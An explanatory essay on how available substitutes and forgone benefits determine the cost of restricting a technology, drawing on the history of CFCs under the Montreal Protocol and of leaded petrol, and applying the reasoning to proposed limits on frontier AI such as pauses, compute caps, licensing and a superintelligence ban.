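# Substitutes and forgone benefits as obstacles to restricting frontier AI

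## How substitutes and forgone benefits set the cost of a restriction

Here, "restriction" means any ban, production cap, delay or condition of use that governments impose on a technology they judge dangerous, whether alone or by treaty. Nearly every country gave up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the coolants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, under a 1987 treaty called the Montreal Protocol. No treaty has done anything similar for coal and oil. Much of the difference is due to how well and how cheaply substitutes could do the same job. The same issue arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time, which some researchers want governments to limit.

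A substitute is another way of getting the service that a restricted technology provided. It need not resemble the original. A pump-action bottle has nothing chemically in common with a CFC aerosol can, but it can replace the can for people who want a spray. The forgone benefit is the value people would have had from a technology if it had not been restricted. The net cost of a restriction is the technology's value minus its cost, less the best substitute's value minus its cost.

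### A worked example

Suppose a technology is worth $100 billion a year to its users and costs $10 billion a year to provide, for a net benefit of $90 billion. Its best substitute is worth $98 billion and costs $20 billion, for a net benefit of $78 billion. A ban on the technology therefore costs $12 billion a year, $2 billion because the substitute is slightly worse and $10 billion because it costs more to provide. With no substitute, the ban would cost the full $90 billion.

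Suppose the technology does harm that people value at 40 a year. With the substitute, a ban prevents that harm at a cost of 12 and is clearly worth having. Without the substitute, the ban prevents the same harm but costs more than twice as much as the harm. If research later cuts the substitute's cost from 20 to 12, the substitute leaves a net benefit of 86 and the ban costs only 4.

| | Technology leaves | Best substitute leaves | Net cost of a ban | Gain or loss from a ban if the harm is 40 |
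| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No substitute | 90 | 0 | 90 | −50 |
| Substitute costs 20 | 90 | 78 | 12 | +28 |
| Substitute costs 12 | 90 | 86 | 4 | +36 |

So when a substitute exists, an opponent of the ban who cites 90 as the loss overstates it several times over, while a supporter who assumes no loss because "there are alternatives" understates it by 12.

These sums apply to one use at a time, but most technologies have many uses, and a substitute that works well in one may be useless in another. Suppose spray cans account for 70 of the 100 in value and refrigerators for 30, with costs of 7 and 3 and harms of 28 and 12. A pump bottle replaces the can at the same quality for a cost of 8, and nothing replaces the coolant. Banning the cans then costs 1 a year and prevents 28 of harm, while banning the coolant costs 27 and prevents 12. Banning both costs 28 and prevents 40, a net gain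 of 12, compared with 27 for banning the cans alone. American legislators restricted CFCs in roughly this order. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* describes how Congress first took on the "nonessential" uses, which had ready substitutes and so cost businesses and consumers little or nothing to give up, and left the rest for later.

The date on which a substitute arrives matters as much as its price. If the substitute in the example is five years away, a ban today costs 90 a year to prevent 40 a year of harm, a net loss of 250 before the substitute appears. Announcing the ban today but bringing it into force in five years avoids that loss. This reasoning assumes that the harm done in those five years can be repaired. If it can't, 40 a year is too low a figure for the harm, and the immediate ban may be justified.

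### Who pays

The total cost of 12 is spread unevenly. Suppose the producers of the old technology charge 40 for it, which gives them a profit of 30 and leaves users with 60 of the value, and the makers of the substitute would charge 45. After a ban, the old producers lose 30, the makers of the substitute gain 25 and users lose 7. The net loss is still 12, but the old producers lose two and a half times that. If there are five of them, each loses 6 billion dollars a year, while a hundred million users lose 70 dollars each. Most users will never hear about the hearings on the ban, but the five firms will hire lawyers and attend every one, so a restriction with a small total cost can meet fierce opposition.

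It also matters whether the losers and the winners are the same firms. In the example, a company that makes only the old product loses 30, while one that makes both loses 5 and may favour the ban if it expects a bigger share of the new market. According to Pielke, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported regulation partly because it had its own replacements to sell.

A restriction costs countries that planned to enter the industry, though this cost does not appear in anyone's sales figures. They lose future profits and must buy the substitute from firms in countries that have already grown rich from the original. To them, the restriction can seem to shut them out just as they were about to enter. The usual remedy is compensation, meaning money, technology or security that a country receives for accepting a restriction. The members of the Montreal Protocol set up a fund for this in 1990.

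### Barrett's claim that treaties form when cooperation is cheap

A government can force those who lose from its restrictions to comply, but nobody has that power over countries, so a treaty must be one that countries want to join and do not want to leave. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), used two models to argue that when many countries share a resource, treaties can do little to improve on what the countries would do separately. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, went further and argued that the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small, "when a global agreement isn't really needed".

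In the later paper, each country either cooperates, which here means adopting the restriction, or defects. If z countries cooperate, each defector receives bz and each cooperator receives dz − c. Here c is the cost to a country of its own restriction, and b and d are what each cooperating country adds to the payoff of a defector and of a cooperator, respectively. Barrett assumes that the countries together do best if all cooperate, and that c > d ≥ b > 0, which means every country does better by defecting whatever the others do.

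Set b and d at 1 and c at 10. With 11 countries in the treaty, each receives 11 − 10 = 1. If one leaves, the other ten receive 0 whether they keep to the treaty (10 − 10 = 0) or abandon it, so their threat to abandon it is believable, and the country that left loses its 1. With 200 countries, each receives 190. If one leaves, the remaining 199 still receive 189 each by keeping to the treaty, so they will not abandon it to punish one country. Any country can foresee this and leave, receiving 199 instead of 190, so the treaty does not hold. In general, the threat is believable among N countries only if d(N − 1) is no greater than c. For 200 countries and a cost of 10, that limits d to about 0.05, and each country then gains at most about 0.05 from a treaty that costs it 10.

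Gains from a treaty can also be small because the restriction costs each country so little that most would adopt it on their own. Barrett treats the ozone treaty as an example. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, his chapter for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), cites a 1988 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The study estimated the benefits to the United States of joining the treaty at 3,575 billion dollars and the costs at 21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been 1,373 billion. On those numbers, the treaty "may not have achieved much more" than countries would have done without it.

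In Barrett's notation, c is the net cost of a restriction to one country, so a good substitute lowers it. His claim therefore means that the world agrees on restrictions mainly where substitutes have already lowered their cost, or where the harm at home is so great that the cost hardly matters. Two facts weaken the EPA study as proof. It is an estimate by one government for one country, and several European governments resisted the rules. The United States also had not restricted most uses of CFCs on its own. Dugoua (2023) recounts in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that industry blocked a 1980 EPA proposal to freeze the uses of CFCs beyond aerosols. A restriction can benefit a country far more than it costs and still fail there, for the reasons in the previous section.

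The larger difficulty is telling whether substitutes made the ozone treaty possible or the treaty produced the substitutes. Pielke quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who compared the problem to the chicken and the egg. She argued that without regulation there would have been no substitutes, and without the promise of substitutes many people could not imagine regulation. Research prompted by a restriction that makes the old technology costly or unavailable is called induced innovation. In the worked example, induced innovation lowers the substitute's cost from 20 to 12.

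Dugoua counted patents and scientific articles on the candidate replacements for CFCs, and argues that the treaty itself prompted most of this research. Barrett's model assumes that the cost of cutting stays the same over time. Dugoua proposes a version in which the cost falls as countries cut more. Countries that would refuse a full ban at a cost of 12 can then agree to a modest but binding first cut. Firms respond with research, the cost falls to 4, and countries can agree to the full ban. She accepts Barrett's point that countries sign when they think the cost will be low, but argues that it is a mistake to infer that the cost was already low when they signed.

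The two readings lead to different advice. If substitutes must come first, a government facing a dangerous technology with no substitute can only fund research and wait. If restrictions can prompt firms to develop substitutes, the government should start with a small, binding restriction. But Dugoua's reading depends on a substitute being possible. Chemists had known the replacement compounds on paper for decades, and the remaining work was to make them cheaply, test their toxicity and adapt equipment. A restriction gives firms a reason to search for a substitute but does not guarantee that one exists.

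### What the simple sum leaves out

Some substitutes cause serious harm themselves. If the substitute in the example does 30 a year of damage, the ban costs 42 in total and prevents only 40. Such substitutes are hard to spot in advance. CFCs were one example, and Dugoua notes that chemists designed them in the 1920s to replace toxic or flammable refrigerants.

Where one use has no adequate substitute, lawmakers can permit that use and restrict the others. UNEP's *Decision IV/25*, adopted by the members of the Montreal Protocol, sets a test for such essential-use exemptions. A use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no technically and economically feasible alternative is acceptable for the environment and health. Even then, members may make more of a controlled substance only if they have taken all economically feasible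 steps to minimise the use and its emissions, and existing and recycled stocks fall short. An expert panel also has to report which uses should stop qualifying, so the permission is meant to end when a substitute becomes available. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, an American policy group, describes a case outside this procedure, in which several countries used much of their methyl bromide, a fumigant, for one application without a substitute (C2ES 2016). The treaty's members put off any question of non-compliance until two years after the panel had found that substitutes existed.

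Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves to places or suppliers that the restriction does not cover. If three-quarters of the activity in the example moves abroad, the ban prevents only 10 of harm, and the country still loses close to 12. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Barrett argues in the FAO chapter that this stopped imports from undoing the members' cuts and gave outsiders a reason to join.

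### What restricting frontier AI could mean

This year's leading AI model soon becomes an ordinary one, so a restriction on frontier AI would mostly take away models that nobody has built yet. People would keep the models they have. The net cost of the restriction is therefore the benefit those future models would have brought, minus the benefit people would still get from substitutes, including existing models.

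The loss that remains after subtracting the value of substitutes depends on the kind of restriction. A pause stops the training of more capable models for a time. If those models would be worth 90 a year more than the existing ones, a two-year pause forgoes 180 in total, while a permanent ban forgoes 90 every year. A cap on training limits the computing power that a developer may use to make a model. Users lose whatever larger models would have added, but developers have a strong incentive to get more out of the computing power they are allowed, which reduces the loss and also makes the cap less effective. Licensing requires a regulator's approval for development or release, so the loss comes from whatever the regulator refuses or delays. Of these restrictions, licensing best allows each use to be judged separately.

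A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, would not affect today's uses of AI. Its forgone benefits would all come from systems that do not yet exist, so any estimate of them is close to a guess. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a ban, and the word "premature" leaves room for lifting it later. Even agreements meant to be permanent may end. The paper cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded for an unlimited duration and the United States left in 2019.

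In all of these cases, the forgone benefit of a restriction grows during the same years in which evidence of harm accumulates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to steer early on, when nobody knows its effects, but society has built itself around it by the time the effects are clear.

People who write about AI agreements often compare them to the ozone treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites it alongside the 1922 Washington naval treaty and the American–Soviet missile treaties. Grey and Segerie list three conditions that helped it work: a clear scientific consensus on the risk, identifiable alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that dealt with who would lose. They add that AI development moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate consequences for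 competition. "Identifiable" is a weaker condition than "available", and by Dugoua's account it is the accurate one for CFCs, because their makers knew which molecules to try. For frontier AI, the candidate substitutes are narrow AI, built for a single domain such as weather or protein structure; tool-like AI, which answers questions but does not pursue goals or act on its own; and the same frontier models, developed more slowly.

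## CFCs and the Montreal Protocol: substitutes developed after the treaty

CFCs went on sale in 1928 as refrigerants. Over the next four decades, DuPont and its rivals also sold them as propellants for spray cans, gases for expanding plastic foam, and solvents for cleaning metal and electronics. CFCs do not burn or corrode, have very low toxicity and cost little to make. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people and crops from ultraviolet radiation. Acting on that warning was much harder for some uses than for others.

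### Spray cans

Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in "cosmetic and convenience" sprays, mainly deodorant and hairspray. These sprays produced about half of the world's emissions of ozone-depleting substances at the time, weighted by the damage each substance does, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who worked on the phase-out. Pumps, sticks, roll-ons and cans filled with hydrocarbon gases, which contain no chlorine, could do the same job. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would give up CFC propellants. Other companies followed, and almost all American companies had switched by the time the US government banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. The alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexican manufacturers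 switched too, with their government's support.

Most European companies kept using CFCs in sprays. They told their governments that no alternative existed, although the sprays they exported to the United States after 1978 contained no CFCs. In 1987 sprays still made up more than a third of the world's weighted use of ozone-depleting substances. Even with a cheap substitute available, ending the use of CFCs in sprays took consumer boycotts in some countries and a treaty in much of Europe.

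### Refrigeration, foams and solvents

CFCs were harder to replace in their other uses. A refrigerant has to turn to vapour at a low temperature and, ideally, be neither toxic nor flammable. The most promising replacements were therefore close chemical relatives of CFCs. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. Companies already made HCFC-22 in bulk, but Dugoua notes that its toxicity ruled out most uses other than foams.

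Electronics companies used CFC-113 as a solvent to clean circuit boards, and chemical companies warned that it would be even harder to replace than the refrigerants. The US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, also required its suppliers to use CFC solvents.

DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC capacity in the mid-1970s, spent about $70 million looking for replacements in the second half of the decade, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. By the end of the decade its scientists had identified several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Manufacturers expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and customers would not pay that while they could still buy CFCs. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". The industry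 stopped its research around 1981. An administration opposed to regulation had just taken office in Washington, and over the next two years the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4 per cent.

### Why the largest producer came to favour limits

British scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone layer over Antarctica had thinned far more than anyone had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began modeling the effects of continued growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended a cap at existing levels, and in September 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits.

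DuPont's commercial position made this easier. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), the collapse of the American spray-can market left producers with too many factories. Inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give its large customers discounts. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. The substitutes were projected to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the common CFCs. Making them required complex chemistry and investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, which few competitors could match.

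CFCs sold for roughly $1.50 a kilogram in 1987. At a hypothetical profit margin of 5 per cent, a producer would earn 7.5 cents a kilogram. A substitute at five times the price and a hypothetical margin of 20 per cent would earn $1.50 a kilogram, so the producer could match its old profit by selling a twentieth as many kilograms, not counting the cost of new factories. But it could sell the substitute only if customers could not buy CFCs. Most customers could afford the higher price, because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner.

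DuPont also had reason to prefer a treaty to an American law. American producers had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the 1978 ban, while European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays. DuPont's managers expected strict rules at home if there was no treaty, and they would support a treaty only if American officials ensured that it did not favour European producers.

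How much the profit motive influenced DuPont is a matter of judgement. Its managers maintained that they followed the science, and a company official told Congress that nobody mentioned money in the week of March 1988 when DuPont decided to abandon CFCs altogether. Maxwell and Briscoe think that decision only hastened a change of strategy made in 1986. They attribute the change to a combination of profit, the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation, which seems right. The substitutes had looked expensive since the late 1970s, and their high price became attractive to DuPont only once a restriction was likely.

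### What the 1987 treaty required

The Montreal Protocol required members to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from 1 July 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten more years. These terms are in the official text, published by the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Maxwell and Briscoe instead give 2000 as the deadline for halving CFC production.

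For many countries the first cut, of 20 per cent, was cheap. Sprays accounted for more than a third of the world's weighted use, so a country with an average pattern of use could meet the target just by replacing the CFCs in its spray cans. American companies had already done that, but they could still recover and recycle coolant. In 1987 an international team of experts assembled by the EPA estimated that recovery and recycling would be cheaper than the new chemicals and that companies could start sooner.

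The treaty also made further cuts easier to agree on. Members had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' total consumption could tighten the limits on substances already covered. The new limits would bind every member, including those that voted against them.

The treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members also covered exports. From 1993 a member could no longer subtract its exports to non-members when it calculated its own consumption, so every kilogram sold to a non-member used up part of the seller's allowance. The treaty also gave members five years to decide whether they could extend the import ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have covered circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113.

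Because these rules limited leakage, a company that invested in substitutes could count on most of the world market. Andersen and colleagues add that a significant share of CFC use in developing countries was in multinational companies' factories that made goods for export to richer countries. In Thailand, such exports accounted for 80 or 90 per cent of the use of ozone-depleting solvents.

### Did the treaty produce the substitutes?

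The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun to move to safe alternatives, so a treaty was largely in their interest. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued that the treaty had pushed industry in directions it had considered impossible two years earlier. DuPont's history partly supports both accounts. In 1986 the company knew which compounds to try and had made limited progress with them, but it had no substitute ready to sell for most uses.

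Dugoua points out that Benedick relied on press articles, and she set out to measure the change. She searched American patents and scientific articles for every name chemists use for 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. In the years before the treaty, the average molecule appeared in about five patents and two articles a year, and the numbers were not rising much. Both rose steeply after 1987.

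Chemical research might have grown in those years anyway, so Dugoua compared the CFC substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, a group of chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. She picked the 28 whose patent and article counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987, and subtracted their growth from that of the substitutes. This left about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute from 1988 to 1992, an increase of almost 400 per cent, and about 13 extra articles a year from 1988 to 1995, an increase of more than 500 per cent. The rise in patents became statistically significant in 1989 and the rise in articles in 1990.

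About 40 per cent of the patents named more than one substitute, and this method counts them once for each. Dugoua therefore ran a second test in which she treated the 14 molecules as one and counted each document once. She compared the total with a weighted mixture of pollutants chosen to match it in the years up to 1985, a technique called synthetic control. The estimated increases fell to 135 per cent for patents and about 180 per cent for articles, which are still large and probably the better guide to how much research the treaty prompted. A 1983 estimate was that even limiting CFC production to its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent. On that basis, patents rose by 1.4 to 2.7 per cent for every 10 per cent rise in price, which is roughly what studies of energy prices have found.

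Most of the evidence suggests that companies were not hiding substitutes they had already invented until a treaty created a market. Companies with secret inventions would have hurried to file patents as soon as the treaty was signed, before a competitor could, but Dugoua found that monthly filings climbed only gradually. Secrecy would also have been difficult, because a producer had to test each compound with the customers who would use it. And 87 per cent of the companies that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before, although the experienced minority filed more than half of the patents. However, DuPont and Allied, another large American chemical company, filed patents within weeks of the signing that later inventors cited heavily, so both probably had a head start on some technologies.

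Public alarm is another possible cause, since scientists linked the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs only months after the signing. Dugoua looked separately at six substitutes used only in industry, where consumers would not see them, and found that patents on almost all of them also rose sharply.

Dugoua's 2025 study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* estimates the combined effect of the 1987 treaty, the stricter agreements of 1990 and 1992 and the national laws that put them into effect, so it does not show what a 50 per cent cut would have achieved alone. DuPont had also restarted its research in 1986, before the treaty, presumably because its managers expected limits of some kind. Even so, most of the work on substitutes came after companies began to expect a restriction, as Dugoua also concludes.

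### From half to nothing

Six months after the signing, a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Hoechst, Germany's largest producer, accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988 and in April 1989 set a deadline of 1995. In early 1989 the European Community decided that by 2000 it would stop using the CFCs that the treaty controlled, and President Bush made the same promise a day later, "provided that safe substitutes are available". The treaty's technical panel reported that year that countries could cut CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000 with existing technology.

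Members then rewrote the schedule twice. The table gives the limits for industrialised countries as a share of their 1986 consumption of the main CFCs.

| Agreement | Limit | Takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal, 1987 | 80%, then 50% | July 1993, July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50%, then zero | January 1995, 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | zero | 1996 |

The January 1995 date comes from the amended treaty text in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium.

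Falkner argues that companies' decisions about technology drove this tightening more than diplomacy did. He notes that the major producers had already committed to giving up CFCs by the time governments met in London. Dugoua sees a series of treaties, each of which made the next one affordable. The two accounts can be reconciled. DuPont promised to give up CFCs nine months before the treaty came into force, so it was acting on rules it expected. Governments, in turn, needed to see companies invest before they were persuaded that a full ban was feasible.

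Industries replaced CFCs at different speeds. European spray-can makers first considered HCFC-22, which chemical companies were offering them, but switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper. American makers of foam food packaging agreed with the EPA and environmental groups to stop using CFCs within a year. The biggest surprise was in electronics. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a water-based method, and other companies found ways to solder that left nothing to clean. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. DuPont had been developing a replacement chemical that its customers no longer needed. Maxwell and Briscoe describe CFC-113 as the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

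Refrigeration and air conditioning were slower to change. Their use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990, partly because manufacturers waited for chemical companies to supply a replacement. Car makers eventually chose HFC-134a and announced their choice before any company was producing it commercially, which gave chemical companies the confidence to build factories. But the air conditioners in the 140 million American cars already on the road still used CFCs. When DuPont planned to stop producing CFCs in 1994, the US government, under pressure from car makers, asked it to continue for another year.

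Andersen and colleagues estimate that HFCs replaced the earlier substances in only about 15 per cent of their former uses. For the other 85 per cent, people switched to methods that need no fluorine chemicals, kept the substances from escaping, or did without the product. This complicates Dugoua's test, which relies on patents on 14 molecules and so misses changes such as a new way of soldering. Her figures may therefore omit much of the innovation that the treaty prompted. They also leave out uses that people gave up because the substances cost little to replace, and for those uses Sunstein's argument is stronger than hers.

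### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HCFCs still damage ozone, though much less than CFCs. DuPont had hoped to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand with them, and warned that even the threat of regulation would discourage investment and keep customers on CFCs longer. The treaty's members nevertheless set an end date for HCFCs in 1992 and brought it forward in 2007.

HFCs contain no chlorine, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Rabe (2026), in *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, estimates that they offset about a tenth of the Montreal Protocol's climate benefit, which was large because CFCs also trap heat. Given the treaty's overall benefits, HFCs were worth accepting despite this harm. But the harm was growing, because demand for cooling was rising quickly and increasing HFC emissions.

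Hydrocarbons had existed for years and were a better substitute for some uses. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company to build refrigerators cooled by them, and by 1996 these made up 90 per cent of the German household refrigerator market. American safety rules effectively kept them out of the United States, where manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a. The rules had a purpose, since hydrocarbons are flammable, but the contrast between the two countries suggests that chemical companies' close ties to refrigerator makers helped decide which substitute each market adopted.

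In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which adds HFCs to the treaty. It requires industrialised countries to cut production and use by 85 per cent by the mid-2030s and gives developing countries until the 2040s, but it does not ultimately ban HFCs. Rabe cites a projection that the world would be 0.4 degrees Celsius cooler in 2100 with full participation than with continued use of HFCs. By April 2026, 163 countries and the European Union had ratified the amendment. Countries that do not comply again face losing access to members' markets.

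US commitment has become uncertain. In 2020 President Trump signed a law to cut HFCs, and in 2022 the Senate approved the amendment. Since Trump returned to office, Congress has stopped paying into the treaty's fund for developing countries, which used to get a quarter of its money from the United States. Rabe expected the EPA to propose delays during 2026, possibly of up to ten years. Neither Trump nor Congress had moved to withdraw by April, and many American manufacturers still supported the amendment, partly to protect their exports.

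The European Union cut its HFC use by more than 40 per cent between 2015 and 2023. By 2020, more than 26,000 European supermarkets had stopped using HFCs for cooling, compared with 600 in the United States. Many of the replacements are gases such as ammonia, propane and carbon dioxide. Others are HFOs, a newer family of fluorine chemicals that warm the climate far less than HFCs, but some of the new synthetic coolants break down slowly in the environment if they leak.

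## Leaded petrol: several partial substitutes and a slow phase-out

Chemical companies did most of their work on CFC substitutes once they expected limits, but oil refiners already knew several ways to replace the lead in petrol when the US government began to restrict lead in the 1970s. Each substitute cost more than lead, and refiners needed a mixture of them.

A petrol engine compresses fuel and air before a spark ignites them. If the mixture burns too early, the engine "knocks", which wastes power and can damage the engine. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knocking. More powerful engines compress the mixture harder, so they need more octane. From the 1920s, refiners added small amounts of lead compounds to petrol because no other source of octane was as cheap.

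### Catalytic converters

American drivers first moved to unleaded petrol mainly because lead ruins catalytic converters, rather than because of its effects on health. Carmakers fitted converters from the 1975 model year to cut other pollutants in exhaust, so the EPA required all but small petrol stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. It also made carmakers shape the fuel inlets of cars with converters so that only an unleaded nozzle would fit. Demand for leaded petrol then shrank as people scrapped their older cars.

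This turnover reduced lead more than the later limits on refineries did. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes about 36 per cent of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988 to the limits. But the limits brought the fall forward. By 1981 lead had dropped to a level that turnover alone would have reached in about 1987.

| From | Limit on refineries |
| --- | --- |
| October 1979 | 0.5 grams per gallon, averaged over leaded and unleaded petrol (looser for small refineries) |
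| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per leaded gallon |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per leaded gallon |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per leaded gallon |
| January 1996 | No lead in petrol for road vehicles |

The 1979 limit encouraged refineries to make more unleaded petrol because it applied to the average lead content of all their petrol. A refinery whose output was half unleaded could put a full gram of lead into each leaded gallon and still average 0.5 grams. By 1982 unleaded petrol was well established, and the EPA switched to a limit on leaded petrol alone.

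Drivers slowed the decline in lead use by putting leaded petrol, which was cheaper at the pump, in about 16 per cent of the vehicles that needed unleaded. In 1982 the EPA expected refiners to use 21.4 billion grams of lead in 1988. By March 1985, when it announced the stricter limits, it had raised that forecast to 35.7 billion (EPA, 1985).

EPA stopped at 0.1 grams because it feared that some older engines needed a little lead to protect their valve seats, the surfaces on which the valves close. It estimated that a complete ban in 1988 would cost refiners $149 million and bring benefits of $193 million to $635 million, but it chose to wait. By the time the ban came, almost no lead remained in petrol. EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*, written for other governments in 1999, concluded that valve-seat damage affected a negligible share of vehicles on the road.

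### Replacing the octane

Isomerization, a process that turns straight-chain molecules into branched ones that resist knocking, supplied about 40 per cent of the octane that refiners had to replace in the final cuts to lead. Additives such as MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether) supplied about a third. Most of the rest came from three other refinery processes: reforming, alkylation and catalytic cracking.

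At first refiners could run their existing equipment harder, and the EPA judged that the industry could meet even the 0.1 limit that way. In the longer run they had to invest, mostly in technology that already existed. Kerr and Newell, cited by Newell and Rogers, found that refineries adopted isomerization much faster as the limits tightened.

### Large refiners and small ones

Small refineries often lacked more sophisticated equipment, so removing each gram of lead cost them more. Many had opened because oil price controls in the 1970s favoured them. The number of American refineries grew from 268 in 1973 to 324 in 1981, when the government ended those controls, and then fell back within two years. Small refiners also asked for relief from the lead limits.

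At first nearly the whole industry wanted the limits lifted, and the Reagan administration considered relaxing them. But several large refiners had already invested in removing more lead than the rules required. They realized that strict limits, without exemptions for small refineries, would hurt their competitors more than themselves, much as DuPont had seen an advantage in limits on CFCs. In 1982, new evidence on lead's health risks also made it hard for the administration to relax the limits.

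The makers of lead additives continued their opposition, arguing that the limits were unnecessary because lead was already disappearing from petrol. That was partly true, but each year of delay also gave them another year of sales.

### Trading and banking lead credits

The compromise kept the limits but let refineries trade lead credits. From November 1982, a refinery that used less lead than its limit allowed could sell the difference to one that used more.

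Suppose two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol per quarter, with 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, and the limit falls to 0.5 grams. Each has to remove 60 million grams. Refinery A has modern equipment and removes lead for 1 cent a gram, while refinery B pays 5 cents. If each complies alone, A spends $0.6 million and B spends $3 million.

If they can trade, A cuts its lead to 0.1 grams a gallon. That costs it $1 million and leaves 40 million grams of its allowance unused, which it sells to B at 3 cents a gram for $1.2 million. B now removes only 20 million grams itself, at a cost of $1 million. The petrol contains 100 million grams of lead either way, but the cost of removing the rest falls from $3.6 million to $2 million. A gains $0.2 million instead of losing $0.6 million, and B pays $2.2 million instead of $3 million.

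A could also have banked its spare 40 million grams. The EPA let refineries bank unused allowance during 1985 and use it until the end of 1987. Under the 0.1 limit, A's allowance in 1986 would have been only 10 million grams a quarter. By adding 10 million a quarter from its bank, it could have made petrol with 0.2 grams of lead a gallon for a year while it installed new equipment.

Refineries banked 10.6 billion grams of lead credits, more than the EPA had expected, and Newell and Rogers estimate that banking saved them over $225 million. By mid-1987, the credits traded in a quarter equalled more than half of the lead in use. Small refiners mostly bought credits and large ones mostly sold them, but the small refiners still did better than they would have under a uniform limit.

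The scheme also attracted cheats. Because the lead limit applied per gallon, anyone who diluted leaded petrol with alcohol earned credits. By early 1986 about 600 "alcohol blenders", mainly large service stations, were reporting to the EPA alongside some 250 ordinary refineries. Their reports were full of errors, and some participants claimed credits for petrol nobody had made. In 1987 the EPA proposed penalties of more than $54 million.

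### What the limits cost

EPA analysts estimated the cost of the 1985 limits with a computer model of American refineries. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, ran it once with the limit at 1.1 grams and again with the tighter limits, and took the difference. Their estimates for 1986 were:

| | Millions of 1983 dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Cost: extra refining | 608 |
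| Benefit: children's health | 600 |
| Benefit: vehicle maintenance and fuel economy | 1,101 |
| Benefit: less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Benefit: lower blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59 | 5,897 |

The agency did not rely on the blood-pressure figure, because the studies behind it were too new to have been widely reviewed. Without it, the benefits were still about three times the cost. The figure for children was probably too low, because it covered medical treatment and extra teaching for children with high blood lead levels but not any lasting damage.

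By these estimates, savings on maintenance and fuel exceeded the extra cost of refining, so the restriction saved money even before counting health benefits. Leaded petrol still sold because drivers could see the price difference more easily than the savings. Lower-lead petrol cut maintenance costs by about $17 a year for a car driven 10,000 miles. Unleaded petrol cost about 7 cents a gallon more at the pump, or $35 a year at 20 miles to the gallon. The EPA thought the real difference in cost was less than 2 cents a gallon, or under $10 a year, and attributed the rest to retailers' marketing.

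The industry had predicted far worse. *There They Go Again*, Cochran's article for the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, quotes forecasts from newspapers of the time. In 1973 an additive maker claimed in advertisements that the phase-down would waste a million barrels of oil a day. A year later Phillips Petroleum estimated that making unleaded petrol would take an extra 300,000 to 600,000 barrels a day and $8 billion to $15 billion in refinery investment.

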